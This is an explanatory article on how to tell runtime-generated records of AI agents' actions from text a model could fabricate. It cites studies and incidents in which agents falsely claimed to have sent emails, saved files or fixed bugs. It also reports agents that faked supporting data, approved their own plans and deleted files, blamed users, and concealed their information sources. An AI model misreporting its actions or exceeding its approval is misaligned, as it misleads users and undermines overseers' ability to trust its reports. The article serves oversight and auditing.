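# Provenance of AI agents' messages: telling runtime notifications from text a model could fabricate

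## The parts of an AI agent and which of them writes each message

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks for a person by combining a language model with ordinary software. The language model takes in text and produces text. The software sends emails, edits files or queries databases when the model's output contains a request to do so. Users learn what an agent has done mostly by reading messages. The model writes some of these messages, and the software generates others at the moment something happens. The two kinds can look identical on a screen.

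The difference matters because the sentence "I sent the email" can appear whether or not a mail server received an email. A reader has to establish both whether the email was sent and which component wrote the sentence. Identifying the component doesn't establish whether the email was sent, because a component with no access to the outcome may still produce a true statement, and one with excellent access may record a wrong entry.

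### Model, runtime, tool and outside service

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model can describe sending an email, but another program has to run to send it.

That other program is the runtime, which builds the text that goes into the model, carries out the model's requests and keeps the records. Engineers also call it the harness or the host system. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses "harness" for all code that runs between one call to the model and the next, including code that shortens old history and code that reads and writes the agent's memory. The paper cites a comparison in which the same model used up to 40 times as many tokens (the small units of text that models process) per solved task in one coding harness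 as in another.

A tool is a function that the runtime can run, such as one that sends an email. According to Anthropic, the model never receives the function's code, only a description of the tool and, later, whatever result the runtime returns. OpenAI's *Function calling* adds that GPT models receive these descriptions as input text, in a syntax they were trained on. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request containing the tool's name and the values to use. The call is only text and has no effect outside the model until the runtime acts on it.

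Behind many tools stands an outside service, in this case a mail provider, which belongs to a different company and has its own records.

Who operates the runtime depends on the tool. For most tools, the developer's own application runs the code. For a few, including web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, and the developer's application usually receives an account of what ran once the work is finished. The developer is then relying on another company's account of the execution. A developer would normally build its own tool for sending a firm's email, and the example below assumes that.

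### The supplier email, from request to answer

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a supplier that a delivery has moved to 14 May. The runtime places this request in the model's input, together with the description of a tool named send_email that takes an address and a body. The model then returns a sentence of prose and a tool call as separate parts of one output. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* has a weather example with the same two parts, a block of text announcing that the model will check the weather, followed by a block with the tool's name, its input and a unique identifier for that call. The response also includes a stop reason, a field that shows the runtime why the model's output ended. Here it indicates that a tool should run.

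The runtime reads the name and the values, runs the function and contacts the mail service. It writes the service's response into a tool result, attaches the identifier of the original call, and sends the model the whole conversation, which now consists of the request, the model's first output and the tool result. The model then produces its final answer. The stop reason now has a different value, so the runtime leaves the loop and shows the answer to the user. Longer tasks repeat the cycle as needed.

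The mock transcript below sets out the run line by line, with invented wording and identifiers.

| Line | Content | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Email the supplier that the delivery has moved to 14 May." | User |
| 2 | "I'll let the supplier know about the new date." | Model |
| 3 | Tool call, identifier call-71: send_email, to orders@supplier.example, body "Please note that the delivery has moved to 14 May." | Model |
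| 4 | Request to the mail service to send that body to that address | Runtime, with the body copied from line 3 |
| 5 | "Accepted for sending, message M-2291" | Mail service |
| 6 | Tool result for call-71: "Accepted for sending, message M-2291" | Runtime, with wording copied from line 5 |
| 7 | "I sent the email. The supplier now has the new delivery date." | Model |

Lines 4 and 6 have mixed authorship. The runtime made the request in line 4, but the model wrote the body, which is the text the supplier reads in the email. The runtime and the mail service only transmitted that text. In line 6, the runtime confirms that the mail service gave this answer to this request, but the service wrote the answer.

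Labels in the stored conversation do not reliably show who wrote a message. In Anthropic's format, a tool result is sent in a message with the role "user", the same role as the person's request in line 1, and only a type field inside the message marks it as a tool result. OpenAI gives tool output its own item type.

The identifier is more useful because a model may request several tools at once. If it had asked for emails to two suppliers, the identifiers would show which result belonged to which request.

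In line 7, the model also slightly overstates the result in line 6, which can happen even when a run succeeds. The mail service had only accepted a message for sending, but the model wrote that the supplier "now has" the date.

### Nothing forces the sentence to match the call

Nothing in the loop links the sentence in line 7 to the call in line 3, although the same model wrote both and readers may naturally take the sentence as a report of the call. The runtime parses line 3 and acts on it, but treats line 7 as finished prose and passes it on. In the loop that Anthropic describes, the runtime decides whether to continue or stop from the stop reason alone, and no step compares the wording of the final answer with the list of tools that ran. Developers who want such a comparison have to build it.

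A model can therefore call send_email without mentioning it, or write "I sent the email" when the conversation contains no call. The second case is a fabricated report, the subject of the next section. OpenAI tells developers to expect zero, one or several calls in a response, so the format allows a response in which the model claims to have sent an email but makes no call.

The available controls apply to the model's tool calls, not to the prose of its final answer. Developers on OpenAI's platform can require the model to call at least one tool, or one particular tool. They can also turn on a strict mode that makes the values in a call conform to the tool's description, so a required address field, for example, cannot be missing. Anthropic advises that if a developer is writing code to extract a decision from the model's prose, that decision should have been a tool call.

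Even when a call did run, the model learns about it only from the tool result, which can contain very little. OpenAI leaves the format of the result to the developer. Anthropic makes the content optional, so a valid result may contain only an identifier. If a model says "I sent the email" after such a result, its evidence is at most the absence of an error. If the developer's function returned "sent" without contacting the mail service, the model couldn't tell from that result.

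When a tool fails, the runtime can set an error flag on the result and include the error message. In Anthropic's example, the weather service is unavailable, and the model apologises and gives the reason. The flag and message are only input to the model, so they make an honest answer likely but do not guarantee one.

### Provenance, events, logs and audit trails

The question "who says so?" is about provenance. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the web's standards body, defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing or delivering something, and treats it as crucial to deciding whether to trust information. Its three basic types are entities, the activities that generate them, and the agents that bear responsibility. ("Agent" is broader here than in "AI agent" and covers people and organisations as well as running software.)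 In these terms, line 6 of the transcript is an entity, the execution of send_email is the activity that generated it, and the runtime is the agent responsible. Text generation produced line 7, and the line would have the same kind of provenance even if no email had gone out.

The provenance of an AI agent's message means which component produced it and how a reader can check that. Checking is the hard part, because a line of text can name a false source. Shah and Kathrotia describe a test in which one planted line defeated a naive provenance check on most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Matching each tool result to a call that the system had actually issued, without relying on the origin stated in the result, fixed this.

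An event is a single occurrence in the system, such as the runtime executing call-71 or the mail service answering. A log is a stored series of entries about events. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. Under its *audit trail* entry, the record must also be sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events around an operation, from its beginning to its result. A log with the single line "email sent" would not qualify as an audit trail, because an examiner would need the request, the call, the service's answer and their order in time to reconstruct the supplier email.

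Existing agent logs often fall short of that. In the same test, which replayed stored agent runs through a monitoring program, the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Shah and Kathrotia propose a record with a timestamp, the step and session, the component that acted (model, runtime, sub-agent or user), the person or body responsible, and the approval in force. Runtime code writes the record because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The record goes into a store that the agent cannot modify. Their design assumes the runtime can be trusted and does not address a compromised runtime or an operator who can rewrite the store.

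### Hashes, message authentication codes and digital signatures

Anyone who can write to the storage that holds a record can change the record. Three standard cryptographic techniques help a reader detect a change, and two of them also help establish where the record came from.

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called the hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the input is a one-line email or a year of correspondence. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function* entry compares the hash to a fingerprint. It is not feasible to work back from the hash to the data, or to find two different pieces of data with the same hash. To make changes to the email record detectable, a program computes the record's hash and saves it. A reader can later compute the hash again and compare the two values, which will differ if someone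 has changed "14 May" to "15 May". But computing a hash requires no secret, so a forger who changes the date can also compute a new hash and replace the old one. NIST's *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards in the Fed. Gov't* therefore advises against relying on a hash alone unless the risk of such a forgery is very low.

A message authentication code, or MAC, closes that gap with a secret key, a long number that only certain parties know. The calculation uses both the record and the key, and anyone with the same key can repeat it to check the code. Suppose that the runtime and the user's email application share a key and keep it out of the model's input. The model can write a string that looks like a MAC, but it has practically no chance of writing the correct one for a given record. The drawback is that anyone who can check a code can also create one. In NIST's example, if only A and B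 hold the key and B receives a message with a valid code that B did not create, B can be sure it came from A. Once C has the key too, B can no longer tell A's messages from C's. B also can't prove to an outsider who sent a message, since B could have computed the code itself. According to NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* entry, MACs protect authenticity and integrity but do not provide non-repudiation, meaning protection against a sender who later denies having sent the message.

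A digital signature replaces the shared key with a pair of keys. The private key creates signatures, and the public key checks them. The owner can publish the public key because nobody can efficiently work out the private key from it. To sign the email record, the runtime computes the record's hash and combines it with the private key. A reader hashes the record again and runs a verification procedure on that hash, the signature and the public key to find out whether the signature is valid. The supplier, an auditor or a court could all run this check without gaining the ability to forge signatures, so signatures can support non-repudiation. NIST cautions that non-repudiation is ultimately a legal decision, in which a signature is one element. The check is reliable only if the private key stays secret and the reader has good grounds for believing that the public key belongs to the runtime.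 Signed receipts for tool calls, which a later section covers, depend on both conditions. A valid signature on line 6 would show that the holder of the runtime's key signed exactly those words. The signature would still be valid if a bug had made the runtime write "accepted" for a message that the mail service refused.

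## How agents come to report messages they never sent

An agent's report on the supplier email can be false in four ways. The runtime may never have run the email tool, or the tool may have run and failed. The email may have gone out with different content from what the agent describes. Or the agent may have sent the right email but described wrongly how it did so. The table has an invented example of each.

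| Kind of false report | What happened | What the agent tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| No call ran | The runtime never executed send_email | "I sent the email." |
| Failed call reported as a success | The runtime executed send_email, and the mail service refused the message | "I sent the email." |
| Misdescribed content | The supplier received an email giving the date as 15 May | "I told the supplier that the delivery has moved to 14 May." |
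| Misdescribed method | The email went to an address that the model took from an old message | "I used the address in your supplier list." |

The user reads the same sentence in the top two rows, but a developer would look for the fault in different places. If no call ran, the developer would check why the loop between model and runtime ended early. If the mail service refused the message, the developer would check what the model received as a tool result and why its answer doesn't match. None of the labels implies intent. Only the claim with no executed call behind it is strictly a fabricated report, since the runtime did execute something in the other rows.

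### No call ran

Developers usually score an agent by comparing its final answer with a reference text, but an answer can pass that comparison even if no tool ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) instead scores traces, the stored records of each run. It covers 33,583 traces from 13 agents working with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. A program called a structured validator, which uses no language model, checks four conditions: whether the required tools ran, whether the executed parameters match the request, whether any change, such as a new calendar entry, is correct, and whether the values in the final answer come from the right tool results. Apart from the calendar, the simulated tools always return the same result for the same input, so Gurram could rerun the stored calls, and all 10,396 results matched the logs. For 12,673 traces,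 all from open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), only the final answer and the number of steps survive, so the validator could check only the values in the answer.

Part of the study shows that readers can accept an agent's report of a tool result when the agent ran no tool. Three people labelled 100 traces as correct or incorrect, using a short description of each task but without seeing the right answer. The validator could score 85 of these traces and disagreed with the majority label on 18. An adjudicator then compared the 18 with the recomputed tool results, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool, and the annotators had accepted it.

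A crude automatic score does no better. Gemini-2.0-Flash got 63.4% of 306 tasks right on a test that looks for words from the reference text in the answer. It got only 5.6% right when the validator scored the same traces, because the model had run no tool in 94% of them.

Gurram's headline rates of fabricated tool use range from 0 to 42.5% of traces, depending on the model. They come from 2,150 of the 33,583 traces, 50 or 200 per model, taken from an experiment in which the runtime altered one value in the agent's first tool call. A simple rule, separate from the validator, marked a trace as fabricated if the agent had received no tool output but its answer claimed an action or result that only a tool could have supplied. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B had no such traces, though with only 50 runs GPT-4o's true rate could be as high as about 7%. Eight models fell between 6.5% and 18%, Gemini-2.0-Flash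 reached 38.5%, and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B reached 42.5%.

These figures are lower bounds. When Gurram compared the rule with a language-model judge, the rule rarely flagged a trace the judge had cleared, but missed about a third of those the judge labeled fabricated. The traces in this comparison have no human labels yet.

The logs also show how most of these reports arose. Gurram's agents did not use structured tool calls but an older arrangement, in which the model writes everything as plain text and a parser (a program that picks out the meaningful parts of a text) looks for marked lines. Applied to the supplier email, a run would go wrong like this:

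1. The runtime gives the model the task, the names of the tools and the format for using them. A line starting with "Action:" requests a tool, and a line starting with "Final Answer:" ends the task.
2. The model writes an action line requesting an email to the supplier. The runtime should now interrupt the model, send the email and return the result.
3. Nothing interrupts the model, because the developer has not set a stop sequence, a string of characters at which text generation halts. The model carries on in the same completion (one uninterrupted stretch of output) and writes a final answer saying that it has sent the email.
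4. The parser gives priority to a final answer over an action. It finds one, ends the run and passes the answer to the user. The runtime never executes the action.

In this experiment, 469 traces from proprietary models contained no executed call. In 462 of them, the model had requested a tool but written a final answer in the same completion, and the runtime discarded the request. Some of the 469 did not end in a false report, because the model wrote a placeholder or a statement of intent as its final answer. The language-model judge classed 272 of the 469 as fabricated, according to the sum of Gurram's counts for the individual models.

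Gurram attributes this to both the model and the runtime, which seems right. The model stated a result before the action had run, but a parser that executed the action first would have discarded the premature answer or at least given the model a chance to replace it. Gurram suggests using structured tool calls (also called native function calling), a stop sequence after the action, or a rule that rejects any final answer following an unexecuted action.

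One comparison supports the first of these. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of traces under the text-based arrangement and in 93.5% under native function calling. Gurram does not give the fabrication rate under native function calling, but across the 13 models, fabrication closely followed the share of traces without a tool call, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

The simulated tools are a less likely cause. In a smaller test with a different set of tasks, four OpenAI models fabricated in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, such as web search and a Python interpreter.

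All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-3.5-Turbo is far older. Developers who use structured tool calls also avoid the parser fault. Gurram's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent built in late 2026 would claim to have sent an email it never sent. The mechanism is the more lasting finding, because it can recur in any runtime that lets a model write the end of a task before the tools have run.

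Evidence from ordinary use is anecdotal but includes cases closer to the supplier email. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched the social network X for posts sharing screenshots or links that showed an AI system misbehaving. They collected about 3.4 million posts, used one language model to narrow these to 183,420, and used another, Claude Opus 4.6, to score those for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. After merging duplicates, they counted 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, including some behaviour that is only related to scheming, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

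One of those incidents lasted for months. A user submitted edits to xAI's Grokipedia through conversations with the chatbot Grok, which told the user that the edits were in a review queue. Grok supplied ticket numbers, promised decisions within 48 to 72 hours and described escalating submissions to human teams. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, no such systems existed or were accessible to Grok. Common Dreams (2026), a news outlet that covered the study, quotes the user's conclusion that nothing submitted in the chats had any connection to a review. As with the supplier email, the user waited for people to respond to messages that nobody had received.

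In another incident, Claude Opus 4.6 told a user that it had saved files to disk when their contents existed only in its context window, the text a model can read at a given moment. The user asked twice for confirmation, and the model gave it both times. The user lost the data when the software shortened the context. Checking the disk would have shown that the files had not been saved, but asking the model again only produced more text written by the model.

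Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 reports in the first month and 319 in the last. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose much less, by a factor of 1.7. The increase in reports could reflect more misbehaviour, more people using agents or better screenshots, and they acknowledge that some of the transcripts may be fake. The counts don't measure the proportion of tasks that end in a false report, because people rarely post about an email that went out normally.

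### The call failed and the agent reported success

If the mail service refuses the supplier email and the runtime passes the refusal on, the model can read in its input that the email was refused. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested what agents do in this situation. They gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks and eight tools, including file access, a database, a web server and a restricted command line. They then made the tools fail in nine ways, ranging from a timeout to a query that returned only some of the data. This produced 2,100 runs with a planned fault, although in 118 of them the agent never made the call that would have triggered it.

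Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than any of the four agents, graded each run's final answer against the known correct answer. Overall, 45.6% of runs ended correctly and 37.1% ended in what Kaynar and colleagues call honest failure. The remaining 17.3% ended in fabrication, which they define as asserting wrong or unsupported values.

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
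| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Their definition covers more than fabricated reports. For example, one agent ran a real query on a table of sales, received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, when the correct figure was $48,750. The study also provides little evidence about claims to have completed an action. None of the tools sends email, and a false "I saved the report to a file" could have been counted as an honest failure, because that category includes answers that state no result.

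The results are still useful for the supplier email because they show which failures agents tend to miss. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs when a fault returned partial data. When the operating system denied permission to read a file, they fabricated in 15.3% and reported the failure honestly in 78.1%. Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying mechanism silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts damaged data as valid when it first receives it and bases its answer on that data. Where a call kept failing visibly, agents that retried it three times or more fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or not at all. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that agents retry a broken tool until they run out of steps and then invent something.

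Different faults hit different tools and tasks, so comparing them leaves some doubt about the cause. A further experiment removed most of that doubt by breaking the same call at the same point and changing only what the call returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data and in 16.0% when they were told plainly that the data was unavailable. The gap was wide for DeepSeek-V4 (25% versus 0%) and small for Llama-3.1-8B (37% versus 33%).

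If this carries over to email, a mail service that answers "refused: unknown recipient" is fairly safe. A tool that returns only an identifier or a word like "processed" after a refusal would cause more trouble, because the model would have no sign of the refusal. An email that the mail service accepts can still fail to reach the supplier, a separate problem that a later section covers.

Instructions not to fabricate help only when the agent can see that something has failed. Kaynar and colleagues added a short clause telling agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, and from 15% to 6% after permission errors. It did not fall on partial data (38% before, 40% after), because an agent that hasn't noticed a gap has no reason to report one. Removing the step in which agents reason in writing before acting had a larger effect, raising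 fabrication to 25.6%.

In one of the incidents on X, a user asked the coding agent CofounderGPT to repair a dashboard. The agent said several times that it had fixed the bug when it had not. Then, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, it produced fake data that made the repair appear to work. This goes further than missing an error message, because the fake data also misled the user about the evidence.

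### The call succeeded, but not as described

Suppose the supplier receives an email that says 15 May, but the agent tells the user it wrote 14 May. The model may have put one date in the tool call and another in its answer. Or it may have written 14 May in both places, and faulty software may have changed the date before the email reached the supplier.

Gurram's main experiment reproduced the second situation. After the model wrote its first tool call but before the tool ran, the runtime replaced one value in the call with a wrong but valid one, for example by changing London to Manchester or moving a date by 180 days. The tool accepted the altered call, and the agent could discover the change only from the result. Across 1,085 pairs of runs matched by task and model, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% without the alteration to 74.5% with it. Among pairs in which the altered run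 executed at least one call and no call failed validation, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

Agents seldom caught the substitution. It turned 286 correct outcomes into wrong ones, and in 157 of those the agent never repeated the call with the right value. In 152 of the 157, the model had written the correct values. A user who saw only the final answer would blame the model for the software's mistake. Gurram could tell model errors from software errors because the logs recorded both the values the model wrote and those the tool received. A record of the supplier email would need both as well.

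The validator measured a rise in errors of 22.0 percentage points, but a panel of three language models that scored the same pairs from the final answers found a rise of only 2.5 points. The panel had no correct values to check the answers against, and an answer about the wrong city reads as well as one about the right city.

An agent's report can also be accurate about the operation but wrong about its effect. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) records several such reports from agents that ran for two weeks in early 2026. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging, long-term memory, scheduled tasks and tools. Each ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with unrestricted command-line access, a Proton email account and access to Discord, a group chat service. Four of the six agents named in the setup used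 the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and the organisers encouraged the researchers to try to break things.

One researcher gave an agent named Ash a fictional password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. With the researcher's approval, it reset the email setup on its machine, announced that the reset was complete and claimed that the secret was gone. Its owner then checked the mailbox on the website of the mail provider, Proton, whose records were outside Ash's machine, and found the email still there. The reset had run, but it had only cut off Ash's access to the account.

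In a second episode with Ash, a researcher objected that the agent had named her and her colleagues in a public post, and pressed it to delete the information it held.

Ash removed the names from its memory files and told the researcher that "the record is gone". But the conversation was still open, and its full text, including the names, remained in the model's input. A second researcher noticed when Ash acknowledged in a private chat that it knew the person who had complained. Ash could truthfully have said only that it had deleted the names from its memory files.

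Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures occur, not to measure how often, and their participants were looking for them. They point out that, outside the experiment too, an agent's false report about its own action becomes a false record of the system's state, and people or other programs may base later decisions on it. For example, if an agent falsely records "supplier informed", a purchasing agent that reads the record has no reason to inform the supplier.

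### The agent misstates how it acted

When an agent misreports how it did a task, the error is harder to notice than an unsent email, because the outcome can still be what the user wanted. If the supplier email arrives with the right date, the user has little reason to ask where the agent got the address or who approved the message. But the source can matter a great deal if the address came from a private conversation.

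Ash gave a false account of this kind when it said it would reply "silently via email only" while posting the reply in a public Discord channel, where it also revealed that a secret existed. Only someone who could see both messages could notice the contradiction.

In one case in the collection from X, Claude, working as an agent, generated a message that approved its own plan and asked it to deploy a website. It then deployed the site, deleting files as it did so. When the user objected, Claude said that the approval had come from the user. If the runtime records which component each message came from, its records should settle such a dispute.

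In another case, Google's Gemini mentioned that a user had worked with a particular piece of software. When asked how it knew, Gemini said it had inferred this from the conversation, but it had actually read this from stored personal context.

How much a user can see of an agent's method depends on the product. Some coding agents display each command as it runs. Instinct, an assistant from Spear Street Technology, has no app of its own. According to NDTV Profit's *What Is Instinct?* (2026), people use it over SMS, WhatsApp and voice to manage inboxes, appointments and travel. Users of an assistant like this have little besides its own words to tell them what it did.

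### Error or deception

A false report is an error if the model lacked the relevant information or misread it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use the term strategic deception when a system misleads a person or another agent with untrue information to achieve a misaligned goal, meaning one that departs from what its developer or deployer intends. The sentence "I sent the email" is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

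An investigation of a false report should start with the model's input. If a faulty tool returned the word "sent", the model repeated the tool's error. If the input contained a clear refusal from the mail service, the model had the correct information but may have been careless with it. The model's unprocessed output matters too. In Gurram's 462 traces, it contains the discarded tool request. Since a parser fault explains the missing call, there is little reason to suspect a plan to deceive.

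Some agents also write out their reasoning before they answer, and in the Gemini case that text described a plan to conceal where the knowledge came from. The plan makes an innocent misreading unlikely, but it doesn't establish whose goal the concealment served. Common Dreams reproduces the post that made the case public, and its author read the logs as showing instructions to hide the feature. If Google did give such instructions, the model still misled the user, but while following its developer's instructions. Written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer, a gap that Shaffer Shane and colleagues list among the behaviours they looked for.

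A model's later explanations are weaker evidence. Common Dreams reports that when the user confronted CofounderGPT about the dashboard, it replied that it hadn't thought of it as lying and had been rushing "so you'd stop being angry". Grok admitted to a sustained misrepresentation. Both models were responding to accusations, and a model can produce a fitting confession as easily as a fitting success report. The Grokipedia user concluded that Grok was "clearly programmed like that", but this can't be established from the transcript.

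Experiments can give better evidence because they change one condition at a time. Qwen2.5-14B called tools far more often after a change of interface, and the agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested fabricated less than half as often after a plain denial as after misleading data. Both results suggest that many false reports are ordinary errors. A test for deception would vary the model's incentives or its chance of being caught. For example, if a model made more false claims about sent emails when it was told that nobody would check the mail log, misreading would be an unlikely explanation for the increase. Neither Gurram nor Kaynar and colleagues varied these factors, so their results don't rule out deception in other settings.

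The same caution applies to the 698 incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the scoring model to assume a mundane error when in doubt, and only 30 incidents scored above 6 out of 9. But the model had only posts and screenshots to work from, not the runtime's record of what the agent had received and executed. For most incidents, that record would be needed to tell a lie from a lost tool call.

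### What automatic checks catch

A developer can intercept a false report without knowing its cause. Gurram tested one monitor that compares an agent's answer with its tool results, and Kaynar and colleagues tested another. The two monitors performed quite differently.

Gurram's method follows fixed rules, uses no language model and takes about seven microseconds per trace. It withholds the agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld a third of all answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Most of that drop came from answering less often, since withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered the share to 37.1%.

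Those percentages are based on the crude word-matching score. Gurram also applied the validator to the tasks it could check, and on those the monitor did worse than chance. It withheld answers on 186 tasks, of which the same model without a monitor had got 100 wrong. A random selection of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. The monitor did badly partly because its rule about numbers reacted to list numbering and parts of dates. It also can't detect a fabricated report when no call ran, because there is no tool result to compare with the answer.

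Kaynar and colleagues built a more elaborate and more expensive monitor. After an error, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, follows the agent's steps and can send it corrections. When the agent submits an answer, ordinary code checks whether the main values appear in the tool results and recalculates simple totals. A language model then checks only whether the answer addresses the original question. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct outcomes rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, however, correct outcomes fell by 5.7 percentage points, while fabrication fell by 6.9.

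An early version of the monitor asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. Moving the comparison into code helped because code can look up a value. The change helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs, the monitor never acted because no error had appeared, and a total computed from incomplete rows is consistent with the rows the agent received.

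For the supplier email, the most useful comparison is between the agent's claim and what the runtime did. A program can check whether the runtime executed send_email during this run, to which address, with what body and with what response from the mail service. Neither monitor makes this comparison, and "I sent the email" contains no number to look up. Gurram's validator does something similar after the fact, when it compares an agent's claims about changes with the changes that succeeded. A runtime could do the same before it shows the answer, but it would first have to recognise that a sentence in free prose is a claim to have sent something. A signed receipt, covered in a later section, would let someone outside the runtime make the comparison too.

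## Three ways to send a notification: model text, a tool the model calls, and the runtime

Users rarely see the runtime's record of what an agent executed, but a notification can send part of it to their phones. Suppose the user who asked for the supplier email wants a notice whenever the agent sends an email on her behalf. The developer could forward the model's final answer, "I sent the email." The developer could also give the model a notify_user tool and tell it to call the tool after each email. Or the runtime could send the notice whenever send_email runs, whatever the model does next.

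All three can put the same words on the screen, but they justify different conclusions.

| Property | Model text | Tool the model calls | Runtime-emitted event |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act occurred | No evidence that send_email ran | Shows that notify_user ran, not that send_email ran | Shows that send_email ran, if the runtime's code works |
| The content is true | Depends on the model | Depends on the model, which writes the message | Fields filled by code are as accurate as the code; text copied from the model or the mail service may be false |
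| A notice appears every time | No, the model may leave it out | No, the model may not call the tool | Yes, for the events that the code covers, unless the notifying code fails |
| The notice cannot be imitated | The model can write any sentence at will | The model cannot run the tool by writing about it, but may copy the look of its messages | The model cannot produce the event by writing text, but may copy the look of the notice |

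The runtime's column is the strongest, but every entry in it holds only under a condition. One condition concerns copying the look of a notice, a display problem that the next section covers. The others depend on how developers build the notice.

### What a notification tool leaves to the model

The notify_user tool lets the user catch one kind of false claim. If the model writes "I've sent an alert to your phone" without calling the tool, no alert arrives. Any message that does arrive must have gone through the runtime.

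But the user wanted to know whether the supplier email was sent, and a notification sent through the tool is no better evidence of that than the model's final answer. A model that would write in its final answer that it sent an email, without having called send_email, can write the same thing in a call to notify_user, and the runtime will deliver it. The notification could even be more misleading, since a push notification may look more official than a line of chat.

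The model also determines whether and when to call the tool. It might output calls to send_email and notify_user together, before the mail service responds. If the service then rejects the email, the user's phone may already show "Emailed the supplier". Instructing the model to notify the user after each email makes the notify_user call likely but not certain, so a user who gets no notification can't conclude that the agent sent no email.

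A developer can limit the model's control by changing what the tool accepts. Instead of a free-text message, notify_user could take the identifier of an earlier call, such as call-71, and the runtime could write the notice from its own record of that call. If the identifier matched no executed call, the tool would return an error. The model would still choose whether and when to notify, but it couldn't choose the wording or announce a call that never ran.

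### When a message sent through a tool is good evidence

A message the model sends through a tool can be reliable even though the runtime did not emit it. The supplier email is one example. The model requested it and wrote its body, but once the runtime has recorded the call, with the address, the body and the mail service's response, the user has good evidence that the agent submitted exactly those words for sending. A separate notice from the runtime would be based on the same execution, so it would add no further evidence.

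The difference from notify_user lies in what the user wants to know. Sending the email is the act in question, so a record of the send_email call answers it directly. A notify_user message only describes that act. A record of the notify_user call proves that the description went out, and the description may be false. (The same limit applies to the email's body. The record shows that the agent told the supplier about 14 May, not that the delivery has really moved.)

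Calls to notify_user are still worth recording, because an examiner can then check each notice against the recorded calls to send_email, as they would check a claim in the final answer. In both cases, all the evidence comes from the record rather than from the model's claim.

OpenClaw, the agent framework that Shapira and colleagues used, records some tool-sent messages in this way. During scheduled check-ins, a model can write to the user with a messaging tool. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the status command lists such a message as sent once the runtime has confirmed that it was sent. When the runtime can't deliver an alert or confirm its delivery, it stores the alert's text and the reason. In both cases, code records the delivery status of a message the model wrote.

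### A runtime-emitted event, step by step

Claude Code, a coding agent, lets developers attach their own programs to fixed points in a run. Anthropic calls these attachments hooks. Some run once per session or once per turn, and others run on nearly every tool call. The one that suits the supplier email is PostToolUse, which runs immediately after a tool completes successfully. If a developer had connected send_email to Claude Code, the event would unfold like this:

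1. **Trigger.** The send_email function finishes without reporting an error. Claude Code compares the tool's name with the names that the developer chose for the hook and finds a match.
2. **Fields filled by code.** Claude Code creates a structured record and enters the session's identifier, the kind of event and the time the tool took to run.
3. **Copied fields.** Claude Code adds the values that went into the tool and the response that came out.
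4. **Destination.** Claude Code passes the record to the developer's program, either on the same machine or at a web address. That program writes the notice and sends it to the user's phone.

The table shows the main fields for the supplier email, with invented values.

| Field | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| session_id | s-204 | Runtime |
| hook_event_name | PostToolUse | Runtime |
| tool_name | send_email | Model's choice, which the runtime matched to a tool it has |
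| tool_use_id | call-71 | Copied from the tool call |
| tool_input | orders@supplier.example, "Please note that the delivery has moved to 14 May." | Model |
| tool_response | "Accepted for sending, message M-2291" | Mail service |
| duration_ms | 640 | Runtime |

Anthropic defines tool_input as the arguments sent to the tool. These may differ from what the model wrote, because a hook that runs before the tool can replace the whole input. A developer can compare the two versions by also recording the input when that hook runs. The documented fields include no timestamp, so the receiving program has to record the time itself.

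Fields copied from a tool call can also contain the model's commentary. Claude Code's tool for running commands takes a command and an optional description, such as "npm test" and "Run test suite" in one of Anthropic's examples. The description is only the model's account of what the command does, and it doesn't affect what runs. A runtime notice that showed only the description would present the model's text as if the runtime had verified it.

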